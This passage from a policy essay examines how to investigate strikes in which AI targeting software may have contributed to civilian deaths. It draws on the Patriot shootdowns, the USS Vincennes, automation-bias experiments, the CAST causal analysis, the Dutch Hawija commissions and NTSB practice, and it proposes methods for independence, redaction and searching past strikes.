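The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows why the operator's role matters. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts these as two of the system's 11 engagements in the war. Its author, the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic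 mode.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq on 22 March. As it descended, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a power fault that gave the pilots no warning. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

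After that, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. The precaution failed within two weeks, when radar interference produced a false missile track and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order led to a launch. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a nearby US Navy F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias, since the board knew how the episode had ended. The officer had the authority to refuse, but either did not know or did not remember what his order would do.

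The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Agreement among people who depend on the same kind of system is weak confirmation, so an investigator should ask what each person looked at before counting three approvals as three separate checks.

The crews had also received little help in judging how plausible a warning was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, a friendly-to-enemy ratio of about 4,000 to one. It recommended giving operators more control. At a general's request, the US Army Research Laboratory reviewed human performance in the shootdowns alongside the Army's official inquiry. The laboratory's team recommended stronger operator control and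 reassessing how much expertise crews need, according to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal. An inquiry into an AI-assisted strike should include a similar review of human performance.

### Interviews before the answer is known

People's memories change when they learn how an event turned out. Investigators can't stop witnesses from hearing that civilians died, but they can hold back the logs, the replay results and the corrected database entry until after a first interview. An interviewer should question each witness alone, starting with open questions such as "What did you know about this building?" Asking "Why did you trust the software?" would suggest to the witness that they had trusted it. The interviewer can then show the witness the rebuilt screen, ask about any differences from the first account, and keep both accounts. A mistaken first account is useful because it may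 show what the person believed when they approved the strike.

Recollections alone would have badly misled the investigators of the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. A crew member briefly picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14.

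As the aircraft approached, a sailor reported several times that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain fired with less than a minute to decide.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, contradicted the sailor's report that the aircraft was descending. The recordings showed a normal commercial flight that climbed continuously from take-off. Three other members of the watch had supported the sailor's report, although perhaps not independently. Analysts also used the recordings to reconstruct every button the console operators had pressed and the data available to them. The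 investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the recordings. One explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit.

The first official account had also been wrong. Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Without the tapes, investigators would have had a mistaken official account that matched four sailors' memories.

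Crowe concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its data were accurate, but the system could still have played a part. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet. The large displays he relied on could not show altitude. An investigator who checked only whether the data were correct would have missed both problems.

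### What experiments show about automation bias

The crew of the Vincennes entered the F-14 label themselves, and Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The investigation therefore doesn't support either of two conflicting accounts of the crew's mistake very well. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, attributes it mainly to automation bias, saying that Aegis had labelled the airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues cite it as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's correct advice, saying that Aegis had identified an airliner. Crootof may be partly right, since the crew may have trusted the label they entered because it was on their displays.

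Experiments can measure excessive trust in AI advice separately from the tendency to reject it. For a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this excessive trust levelled off among those who knew more.

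In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Each participant classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and the researchers chose at random whether the AI's advice was correct. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

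Those percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that cadets accepted the advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. These figures are more relevant to an investigator, who already knows that the recommendation was wrong.

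The cadets responded more to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Investigators should therefore find out what commanders and the supplier told operators about the software's accuracy, and compare it with the test results.

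The cadets are better stand-ins for a targeting cell than the public, but not close ones. They had no combat experience, their mistakes harmed nobody, and the experiment did not recreate the pressure for speed in a real campaign. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user generally sees the yellow box first. People who have already committed to an answer may find it easier to resist a machine's advice. The design also could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software did not flag it.

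Other research suggests that studies of lay people overstate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies reporting the bias had used online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing realistic work showed much weaker bias or none. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who use a tool that has been right for weeks may therefore be less prepared for its errors.

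Patriot crews were professionals doing their own jobs, but they trusted a wrong classification, probably because the Army had trained them to trust the system. West Point, by contrast, teaches cadets to match their trust to a system's accuracy. Investigators can't assume that military training protected a reviewer from trusting a wrong recommendation, or that the reviewer behaved like an average survey respondent, so they should ask for the reviewer's training material.

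### Deciding whether the recommendation mattered

Investigators can weigh causes by considering whether the strike would have happened without the recommendation and whether the recommendation made it more likely. The British inquiry into the Tornado used both tests. It concluded that a working identification signal would have prevented the engagement. It could say only that the battery's lack of a second set of identification codes made the accident more likely, but still listed this as a contributory factor.

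The second test is necessary because a strike can have more than one sufficient cause. If software proposed the warehouse as a target on Monday and an analyst working separately from the same outdated entry proposed it on Tuesday, the strike would have gone ahead with only one of the proposals. Investigators who used only the first test would then conclude that neither proposal caused the strike.

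The answers can be uncertain even with good records. Crowe reasoned that without the F-14 label, the crew of the Vincennes would still have treated the airliner as "unidentified assumed hostile" and probably acted the same way. He also thought the false report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive. But Gen. George Crist, then head of CENTCOM, reviewed the same investigation and wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

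Investigators can replace some of this speculation with a test on people, similar to a counterfactual replay. Suppose they give the warehouse file to 40 analysts who don't know the case, under the original time limit and mixed in with ordinary files. Half see the AI recommendation and half see the same file without it. In this invented example, 16 of the 20 who see it approve the strike, compared with 6 of the 20 who don't:

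16/20 − 6/20 = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

The recommendation raised the approval rate by 50 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is wide, about 23 to 77 points, because the groups are small. If the recommendation never deterred anyone from approving, about five in eight of the approvals depended on it (0.50 / 0.80), which would narrowly meet a "more likely than not" standard.

The test covers only the approval decision, but the software may have contributed earlier by bringing the warehouse to reviewers' attention. Investigators should check whether the site was on a target list before the software proposed it, and whether other staff were about to nominate it. Volunteers in a quiet office may also be more careful than reviewers near the end of a 12-hour shift, so the results are better evidence of the difference between the groups than of how often real reviewers would approve.

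### A systems method applied to the warehouse

These tests weigh causes that investigators have already identified. To find possible causes, investigators can use Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST). STAMP, an accident model by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a matter of control. Each level of an organisation should set limits on the level below and receive reports back, and an accident often happens because someone's understanding of the situation no longer matches reality.

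McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013) applied CAST's nine steps to the Tornado. The analysis begins with the hazard, the safety rules that should have controlled it, the organisation responsible for those rules and the sequence of events. It then examines the equipment and works upwards through the levels of command. At each level the analyst asks what went wrong, what people knew and why their decisions made sense to them. The last steps cover communication between levels, changes that increased the risk over time, and recommendations.

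This approach produced findings that a sequence of events alone would not have included. The battery's data link to its battalion headquarters was not working, so the battery did not receive information that could have narrowed the computer's missile criteria to the threats in Iraq. McCarthy points out that headquarters could have passed on this information by voice through a neighbouring battery, and the crew could have typed it in.

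In the warehouse case, the chain of events is short. A database entry goes out of date, the software ranks the site highly, a reviewer approves it and the commander orders the strike. A CAST analysis might look like this:

| Level | What it should have ensured | What went wrong | What people there believed | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database office | Entries match what is on the ground | Nobody rechecked the site after the clinic moved in | No report of a change meant no change | Recheck entries when their imagery reaches a set age |
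| Software team | The ranking reflects how reliable the data are | The ranking ignored the age of the entry | The database office had already checked it | Lower the score of old entries and show the imagery date |
| Reviewer | Someone verifies the target before approval | The reviewer approved it in four minutes without opening recent imagery | A high rank meant that the intelligence was strong | Require a look at recent imagery before approval |
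| Commander | Staff have time to do their checks | 1,000 targets went to 20 reviewers | Two signatures meant two independent checks | Add reviewers or approve fewer targets |

The beliefs column is the most useful because three of the four groups assumed someone else had done the checking. Investigators would then examine communication, for example whether reviewers' rejections ever reached the software team, and changes over time, such as a rise in the number of targets while the number of reviewers stayed the same.

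CAST finds a fault at every level and doesn't rank them, so a commander could adopt the easiest recommendation and ignore the rest. It also depends on evidence about what people believed. McCarthy worked from published summaries and sometimes had to guess, writing for instance that the battalion possibly thought its identification system would be enough. The Defense Science Board, which had classified briefings, also found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. CAST works better with interviews and the two tests of cause, which can show that one of the four faults mattered far more than the others.

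### Is the process to blame, or the AI?

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that investigators and the public should focus on how the military chooses targets. US strikes on the Kunduz hospital and the family in Kabul caused no controversy about AI, and she attributes both partly to confirmation bias. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan and that special operations forces succeeded in more of their missions when they harmed fewer civilians. The military therefore knew how to reduce such mistakes, but under Hegseth it dropped the policies and staff meant to do so. In her view, blaming the software for the school strike in Minab would distract from that decision.

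Her argument has a good deal of support. An outdated database entry can mislead people who use no AI software. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that if standing procedures tell staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders' decisions and not with an operator's bias.

People who blame AI argue that speed and trust in the tool are now part of the targeting process. Software makes it possible to send 1,000 targets a day to 20 people, and its output affects how closely they look. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warns that language models can make false analysis sound persuasive, so commanders and analysts are more likely to accept it, especially in the heat of war. Crootof accepts much of this. She writes that AI can add to the speed and scale of mistakes, and lists automation bias and confusing interfaces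 among the risks. She disagrees with people who blame AI mainly about the remedy, because she thinks careful design of the whole process can deal with most of these problems.

The disagreement matters more for an investigator, who has to decide what to examine. If "the process is to blame" means that nobody needs to look at the software, the inquiry could miss a ranking that ignores the age of its data, and that ranking would go on misleading other reviewers. The inquiry would examine both the software and the rest of the process if the phrase means that the software is one part of a process that commanders designed. For example, if an error got through because the software had raised the number of targets, both the process and the use of AI would need to change.

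Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that leaked findings on the Vincennes blamed the sailors, not Aegis. But Crowe, who defended both the captain and the system, recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

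## Choosing who investigates

Investigators need to be independent of everyone whose decisions they might have to criticise, and when AI contributed to a strike, that includes the company that built the ranking software. An officer whose next promotion depends on a commander will find it hard to report that the commander gave 1,000 targets to 20 reviewers, even if that is the main finding about the warehouse. An engineer from the software company may be just as reluctant to report that the ranking ignored the age of its data.

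### Four tests of independence

The usual starting point is the non-binding *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss research centre, published in 2019. They call for a criminal investigation of possible war crimes and allow administrative inquiries into lesser violations. Investigators should be independent, impartial, thorough, prompt and as open as security allows. Under the guidelines, a military can investigate itself if the investigators had no part in the incident and the people under scrutiny cannot influence the result.

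Applied to a strike that used AI, this gives four tests.

- **The unit that struck.** US rules already exclude anyone directly involved. That should cover the targeting staff who used the software, even if they sat on another continent from the aircrew.
- **The command that ordered the strike.** US assessors can come from this command. Bringing in an outside investigator solves only half the problem if the command then controls the report, as CENTCOM reportedly has with the Minab inquiry.
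- **The office that bought the AI system.** Its staff chose the product, accepted the test results and told operators how accurate it was. An inquiry may find that any of these was a mistake, so they should be witnesses and not members of the team. The same goes for the agency that maintains the target database.
- **The companies that built it.** They have contracts to protect and perhaps lawsuits to fear. An expert who works for a competitor has the opposite interest, which is no better.

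The last two tests will exclude many of the people who know military AI best. Investigators still need their knowledge, but using it without letting these experts shape the findings will be difficult.

### Who could do it

| Investigator | Answers to | Access to evidence and secrets | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's appointee | The commander who ordered the inquiry | Can question troops, and sees what their clearance and the commander allow | The command |
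| Pentagon inspector general | The defense secretary and Congress | Has cleared staff and can subpoena documents, but the secretary can block work on sensitive operations or intelligence | The inspector general, after a security review |
| Military safety board | The senior officer who convened it | Has wide access and can promise witnesses confidentiality | The service, which keeps the board's analysis to itself |
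| Civilian accident board, such as the NTSB | Its own members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Can subpoena evidence and use manufacturers' experts, but has no authority over strikes | The board, which publishes its report and much of the evidence |
| National commission, as on Hawija | The cabinet that appointed it | Depends on what the defence ministry hands over | The commission, after the ministry checks for secrets |
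| International mission | The UN Human Rights Council | Cannot demand records or entry | The mission, without the military's consent |

An investigator appointed by the commander can start soonest and is probably good enough for most cases. An internal inquiry can also be excellent. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry published its own investigation of a 2016 strike on a university building in Mosul that killed seven civilians. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that staff from across the ministry visited the site, interviewed witnesses and found that the intelligence was seven weeks old at the time of the strike. Prosecutors reached the same conclusion about the deaths in a separate examination, the ministry told parliament. But the ministry opened its inquiry only after journalists reported the deaths, seven years after the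 strike. CENTCOM, which supplied the intelligence, still classes the claim of civilian deaths as non-credible.

The Pentagon's inspector general is the strongest existing American option, but it has limits. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), Colby's policy office did not supply the steering committee's governing documents during the inspector general's review of civilian-harm reforms. It also refused a request to observe a meeting and withheld access to the platform that tracked progress. The logs of a classified targeting system would be much harder to obtain than these administrative records. President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025, so the job is less secure than the law suggests. A service's own inspector general, such as the Air Force general who reviewed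 the Kabul strike, has even weaker protection.

International missions have the least access but the most freedom to publish. For example, a UN commission found that the US-led coalition and its Syrian allies did not take all feasible precautions in early 2019, according to The Nation's article *UN Accuses US-Allied Forces of War Crimes in Syria*.

### The Dutch commission on Hawija

The Netherlands appointed a national commission to investigate its June 2015 bombing of a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The public did not learn until 2019 that Dutch F-16s had carried out the strike. Parliament unanimously demanded an inquiry in May 2020, and the cabinet chose Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, to lead the commission.

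In its January 2025 report on the Hawija airstrike, the commission looked beyond the pilots. It found that the intelligence services had missed a large store of explosives and that both militaries should have known people lived in the area. It concluded that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk, and that the Netherlands had too, by not sending an intelligence officer or a lawyer to the air operations centre in Qatar, where they could have checked the target. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) reports that the defence minister accepted every recommendation.

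The commission was less successful at getting records. It knew that a Dutch F-16 had filmed the area the morning after the attack, and it asked for the footage repeatedly over a year and a half, according to its letter (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). In November 2022 the ministry replied that the footage had been overwritten. Two months after the commission reported, a newspaper quoted a senior official who found this implausible. Three days later the minister telephoned Sorgdrager to say that the footage was at Leeuwarden air base. It showed destruction far beyond the target, including in neighbouring residential districts. The commission reopened its inquiry, left its main conclusion unchanged and sharpened several others. In its January 2026 addendum, the commission also reported that the ministry had given it a filtered version of the mission's archive.

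A second commission, under Harm Brouwer, investigated how the footage had gone missing. Commissie-Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026) attributes the loss to misunderstandings and organisational failings, and finds no deliberate withholding. If that is right, the case is more worrying for an AI inquiry, because an honest ministry gave a wrong answer about one video file. A military could easily make the same mistake when asked for a model version or a log of dismissed warnings. Brouwer's team searched the ministry's storage and transmission systems as well as its emails. Sorgdrager's commission might have found the footage years earlier if it had done the same.

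Limited time was another weakness. Airwars' *Official Sorgdrager Commission is reportedly not functioning as intended* cites Dutch reporting that two of the three members could no longer attend regularly, and that the ministry resisted a visit to Hawija on safety grounds. A standing board with full-time staff, its own travel budget and a legal right to search military systems would avoid most of these problems. In the United States, only Congress could create one with enough protection. Until it does, the inspector general could lead the most serious cases with outside specialists.

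### Using the supplier's engineers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has long needed help from companies it may have to blame. After an airliner crash, it can name the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union as "parties" to the investigation. Each can send technical specialists, but not lawyers or insurers' representatives. The specialists join NTSB-led working groups on subjects such as engines or flight data, where they help collect the facts and see them as they arrive. Parties can propose findings, but the board's staff analyse the evidence and write the report, and its members vote on the cause.

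The board can also remove a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving Autopilot in Mountain View, California, after the company published its own account of the crash. The board completed the investigation without Tesla as a party, and in 2020 it faulted both the software and the distracted driver.

In a strike inquiry, the party system would suit a company like Palantir well. Its engineers could help restore the version in use at the time, explain how the ranking worked and identify logs that the military did not know about. Some causes are very hard to find without the developer. Ezell and colleagues list the training data, the feedback that shaped the model, the learning method and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). The engineers would need clearances and a written duty not to brief their company's lawyers, sales staff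 or press office. They could correct factual errors but would not choose the tests or see the draft analysis. The Pentagon office that bought the system should take part on the same terms.

A 1999 RAND study of the NTSB warned of a weakness in this arrangement: the board relied heavily on parties with a stake in the outcome. The study recommended more use of independent experts. The risk is greater with AI, since few people outside the supplier may understand a given system. If the supplier and the Pentagon are in a dispute, as Anthropic and the Pentagon have been, each has a reason to blame the other, so investigators need both sides' accounts and their own tests.

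The families of the dead cannot be parties to an NTSB investigation either. A strike board could at least let survivors and groups such as Airwars submit evidence and questions, and explain in its report what it did with them.

### Safety and accountability

The only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent a recurrence, and the military usually doesn't allow its evidence to be used to punish people. An accountability investigation establishes who was responsible, and its evidence can support discipline or prosecution. Commanders' inquiries into civilian harm normally have both purposes.

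Suppose the reviewer who approved the warehouse had stopped reading warnings about old imagery weeks earlier, because almost every target had one. Investigators would need to know this, since other reviewers have probably done the same. But admitting it could end the reviewer's career, so if the officer asking can recommend punishment, the reviewer has a strong reason to say only that the warning looked routine.

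The US Air Force deals with this by running two investigations of serious crashes:

1. A safety board starts first and aims to finish in about a month. It can promise witnesses that the service will not use their statements against them.
2. The board passes the factual evidence, such as wreckage, recorder data and maintenance records, to a separate accident investigation board. It keeps the confidential statements and its own analysis.
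3. The accident board, with different members, questions the witnesses again without any promise. It writes a report for the families and the public. Federal law keeps its opinion on the cause out of lawsuits, but courts can use the facts.

Courts have upheld this division. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a bomber crash survivor sought the Air Force's investigation report for his lawsuit against the propeller's maker. The appeals court protected the confidential testimony but let him have the mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government does not have to release such statements under freedom-of-information law.

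Both investigations would receive the full strike record and the replay results, and only the confidential interviews would stay with the safety team. If the safety team found signs of a deliberate crime, it should stop and call in criminal investigators, because a state cannot use a safety inquiry to escape its duty to investigate war crimes.

The evidence that protection makes people candid comes mostly from the experience of those who use it. Protection also cannot correct mistaken memories. The sailors on the Vincennes who remembered a descending aircraft were apparently not hiding anything, so a promise of confidentiality would not have changed their accounts. People can also be frank without protection when they are criticising someone else, as soldiers were in the Army's inquiry into the Kuwait attack described below. Protection matters most for people who would have to admit their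 own mistakes.

Keeping a safety investigation confidential mainly disadvantages people outside it. A prosecutor may never hear an admission made to the investigators, and a bereaved family may learn that a reviewer missed a warning without learning why. A military could also label an embarrassing inquiry "safety" to bury it. The safety investigation should therefore go ahead only if a second investigation will publish a report.

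The Hawija inquiries show how difficult the separation can be. The Dutch detachment commander told Sorgdrager's commission that he had considered civilian deaths possible as soon as he saw the attack video. But on the form that goes to prosecutors, he had answered "no" to whether he suspected any, because he had no hard evidence. In 2025 the ministry was investigating whether he had completed the form truthfully, and it said it would not publish the result because it concerned an individual (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2025). Nothing published shows that his candour led to that investigation, but the sequence may make other officers less willing to speak openly to a commission.

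The commission had also promised to destroy its interview records four weeks after publication. It destroyed them about a month before the footage turned up, and then had to reopen the case using its thematic notes. Sealing the records would have protected the witnesses nearly as well.

Britain has tried to serve both aims with one inquiry. The Iraq Fatalities Investigation, in which a judge examines Iraqi deaths involving British forces, publishes its findings but offers soldiers anonymity and, since 2014, further procedural protection. This gives families more than a confidential safety report would, but makes prosecution less likely.

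Pentagon rules already call for a safety investigation alongside the legal one when US forces kill their own troops by mistake. Extending those rules to civilian deaths would be a modest change, and the investigators would mostly need the same skills.

### The team

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI failures into three kinds: how developers built the system, the conditions in which people used it, and errors in how the model processed a task. No single specialist can cover all three. Strike investigators also need to know about the target, the weapon and the people who died.

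The least familiar member is a test engineer who can restore the saved version of the model, design the replays and judge whether a mismatch matters. The engineer must be able to run the model without the supplier. A forensic data specialist should search the military's systems directly, as Brouwer's team did. The team also needs a former targeting officer who knows how staff use the screens in practice, an intelligence analyst, a weapons specialist and a psychologist who studies human error. Someone who speaks the local language should interview witnesses. A lawyer should advise the team but not lead it, since legal and technical questions can easily take attention from each other. Eight people, including the lead investigator, would cover this.

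Some investigators could come from the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and is separate from the offices that buy them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025, so a board might have to recruit from national laboratories and universities instead.

Outsiders can work with secret material, as the Defense Science Board did when it reviewed the Patriot shootdowns. The usual obstacle is time, because a top-secret clearance can take most of a year and the most sensitive programmes need separate permission. A board could keep a list of perhaps 30 specialists who already hold both, and call on them within days. They would work in a secure room, leave their notes there, and submit anything they wanted to publish later for a security check. That check should cover only secrets, because the outsiders would no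 longer be independent if officials could use it to object to their conclusions.

### What redaction permits

In December 2026, CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* described a nearly 400-page, heavily redacted Army report that the broadcaster had obtained. The report covered the attack that killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, on 1 March. It is a recent example of how much a redacted report can still reveal, although the dead were not civilians and the drone was Iranian.

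The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent the deaths and that radar had not detected the drone. The redacted report omits soldiers' names but includes many of their sworn statements, which undercut the conclusion. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) reports that soldiers had asked for a counter-drone system, and one said the Army answered that it was "not a priority" for the site. Another said the Army had turned down a request for overhead cover because a different location came first. U.S. Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East, had ordered the inquiry, so it was probably judging decisions made within its own command. Several survivors had doubted the review months earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

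The readable parts recommend no discipline and contain little analysis of what to improve. Readers can't tell whether the investigators left these out or the Army blacked them out. This ambiguity is harmful because the report would look the same whether investigators never examined the software or their findings about it were secret. The Army gave the families copies but had not published the report after nine months, although Senator Tammy Baldwin had pressed for its release in a letter to CENTCOM in August. The Army's report on the 2024 attack on Tower 22, a base in Jordan, ran to more than 4,500 pages, and the Army withheld over half of them, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

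Better redaction can show readers what caused the harm without revealing operational rules. The Dutch ministry blacked out operational details and personal data in its Mosul report but disclosed that seven weeks passed between the intelligence update and the strike. The maximum delay the coalition allowed remains classified. An inquiry into the warehouse strike could likewise publish that the imagery was seven years old and that the screen did not show its date, while withholding the confidence cut-off and the type of sensor.

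Investigators need the original, unredacted footage. The Hawija commission found it hard to assess video with the technical data covered, which is how parliament had seen it. The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2025) agreed to show some footage in that form but withheld a wider view of the attack, saying it would reveal how F-16s operate. Such limits may be fair when footage is released to the public, but they would hamper an inquiry.

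A US executive order forbids classifying information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment. The rule is hard to enforce when the command that made the error also chooses the redactions. Someone outside that command should make them and give a reason for each, and an outsider with a security clearance should certify that no redacted material contradicts the published findings. Brouwer's commission set a useful precedent when it let the minister check the facts, then published the changes he had proposed and whether it had accepted them.

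### The case against outsiders

Eight cleared investigators would add little to the risk of a leak, because contractors who build and maintain the software already have access to targeting secrets. Military officials can still reasonably object that each additional person with access is another possible leak.

Delay is a better objection to independent inquiries. Sorgdrager's commission took more than four years, and *Iraq Fatality Investigations* (Rafferty, 2025) reported on deaths from 2003. A targeting model could be in use in several wars before an inquiry that slow reports. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to finish a final report, but it publishes the basic facts within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations at any time. A strike board could work the same way and, within the first week, warn other users about a faulty model or database entry. Inquiries inside the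 chain of command aren't reliably faster, as the wait for the Minab report shows.

Commanders also fear that civilians with months to study a decision made in minutes will condemn it, and that officers will become too cautious to protect their own troops. The fear has some basis, since the officer in the second Patriot shootdown was judged with hindsight. A board can reduce the problem by including people with combat experience, hiding the outcome from some reviewers, and leaving discipline to commanders and the courts. It should also judge each decision on what was on the screen at the time, which a good strike record makes much easier.

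An independent inquiry can also clear people. After a 2004 battle in southern Iraq, Iraqi witnesses accused British soldiers of murdering detainees. The Royal Military Police investigated in 2004 and again in 2008 without settling the dispute, according to the report of the UK's Al-Sweady public inquiry. That inquiry, led by a retired judge, obtained the evidence from both investigations and heard Iraqi and British witnesses. In 2014 it found that soldiers had mistreated some detainees but that the murder allegations were false.

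## Reporting the findings and preventing a repeat

If investigators find that an AI recommendation probably contributed to civilian deaths, the military should warn the system's other users, look for past strikes with the same fault, correct the data or the model, and decide whether to stop using the system until the fault is fixed. The military can start all of this before the final report, which may take months. A faulty record can mislead another user the same day.

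Commanders also have a legal reason to act quickly. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, published on the German international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that when a military builds AI into its targeting, the duty to verify targets includes making sure the AI is accurate and reliable. Even if that duty is read more narrowly, a command that has learned of a fault will struggle to claim it had no reason to doubt the next recommendation.

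### Warning other users

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them never handle a target, and people who receive too many irrelevant warnings stop reading them. The military could attach the warning to the affected records instead of sending it to every user. In the warehouse case, it might read, "The imagery for this site is seven years old, although the review date is recent. Open new imagery before approving." This wording gives no details of the strike that exposed the fault.

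In 2026, Adm. Cooper sent his commanders a memo about their duty to protect civilians, which his spokesman called a "general reminder to the force" (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). Such a reminder would not help a reviewer who believes that a school is a naval building. Only a handful of officers could see what service members had told the Minab investigators, CNN's sources said, although the testimony might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). A command can tell others what went wrong while keeping the testimony itself confidential.

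### Searching past strikes

The search should begin with targets that have not yet been struck, because correcting those records can still save lives. Investigators can then estimate how many past strikes the fault affected.

Suppose they want to know how many of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war had an out-of-date record. In this invented example, they pick 300 of those targets at random and compare each record with imagery taken shortly before the strike. Six records are out of date:

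6 / 300 = 0.02

0.02 × 13,000 = 260

A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate. The Wilson formula, a standard way to put a range around a percentage, works well when the count is small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.02, n is 300, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent range. This gives a range of 0.9 to 4.3 percent, or roughly 120 to 560 targets. If investigators checked 1,200 records and found 24 out of date, the range would narrow to about 175 to 385 targets.

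These would not all be mistaken strikes, because an outdated record may miss only a minor change, such as a new roof on a barracks. If one in ten of the outdated records missed a change to civilian use, the best estimate would be 26 mistaken strikes. Six cases are too few to estimate that share, so investigators would have to find the others.

At 30 minutes a record, checking all 13,000 would take 6,500 hours, or about 27 days for 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts. That is feasible, but the records most likely to be wrong should come first, because some of these strikes may have killed people whose families are still waiting for an answer. Software could flag likely errors by comparing every site with public maps. If it flagged 400 records and 200 of them were out of date, analysts could check the flagged records in 200 hours and would find a fault in half of them, compared with one in 50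 records chosen at random. About 60 faulty records would remain among the other 12,600, so the random checks should continue.

Among the flagged records, analysts should start with sites where somebody has reported civilian harm, even if the military rejected the report. The nearly 40 alleged strikes on schools and hospitals that Cooper's staff went through in a weekend would be a good first list. Analysts should then check sites that public sources show as schools, clinics or homes, followed by records with the oldest imagery or an analyst's unanswered question. The military should reopen the civilian harm assessment for each confirmed case.

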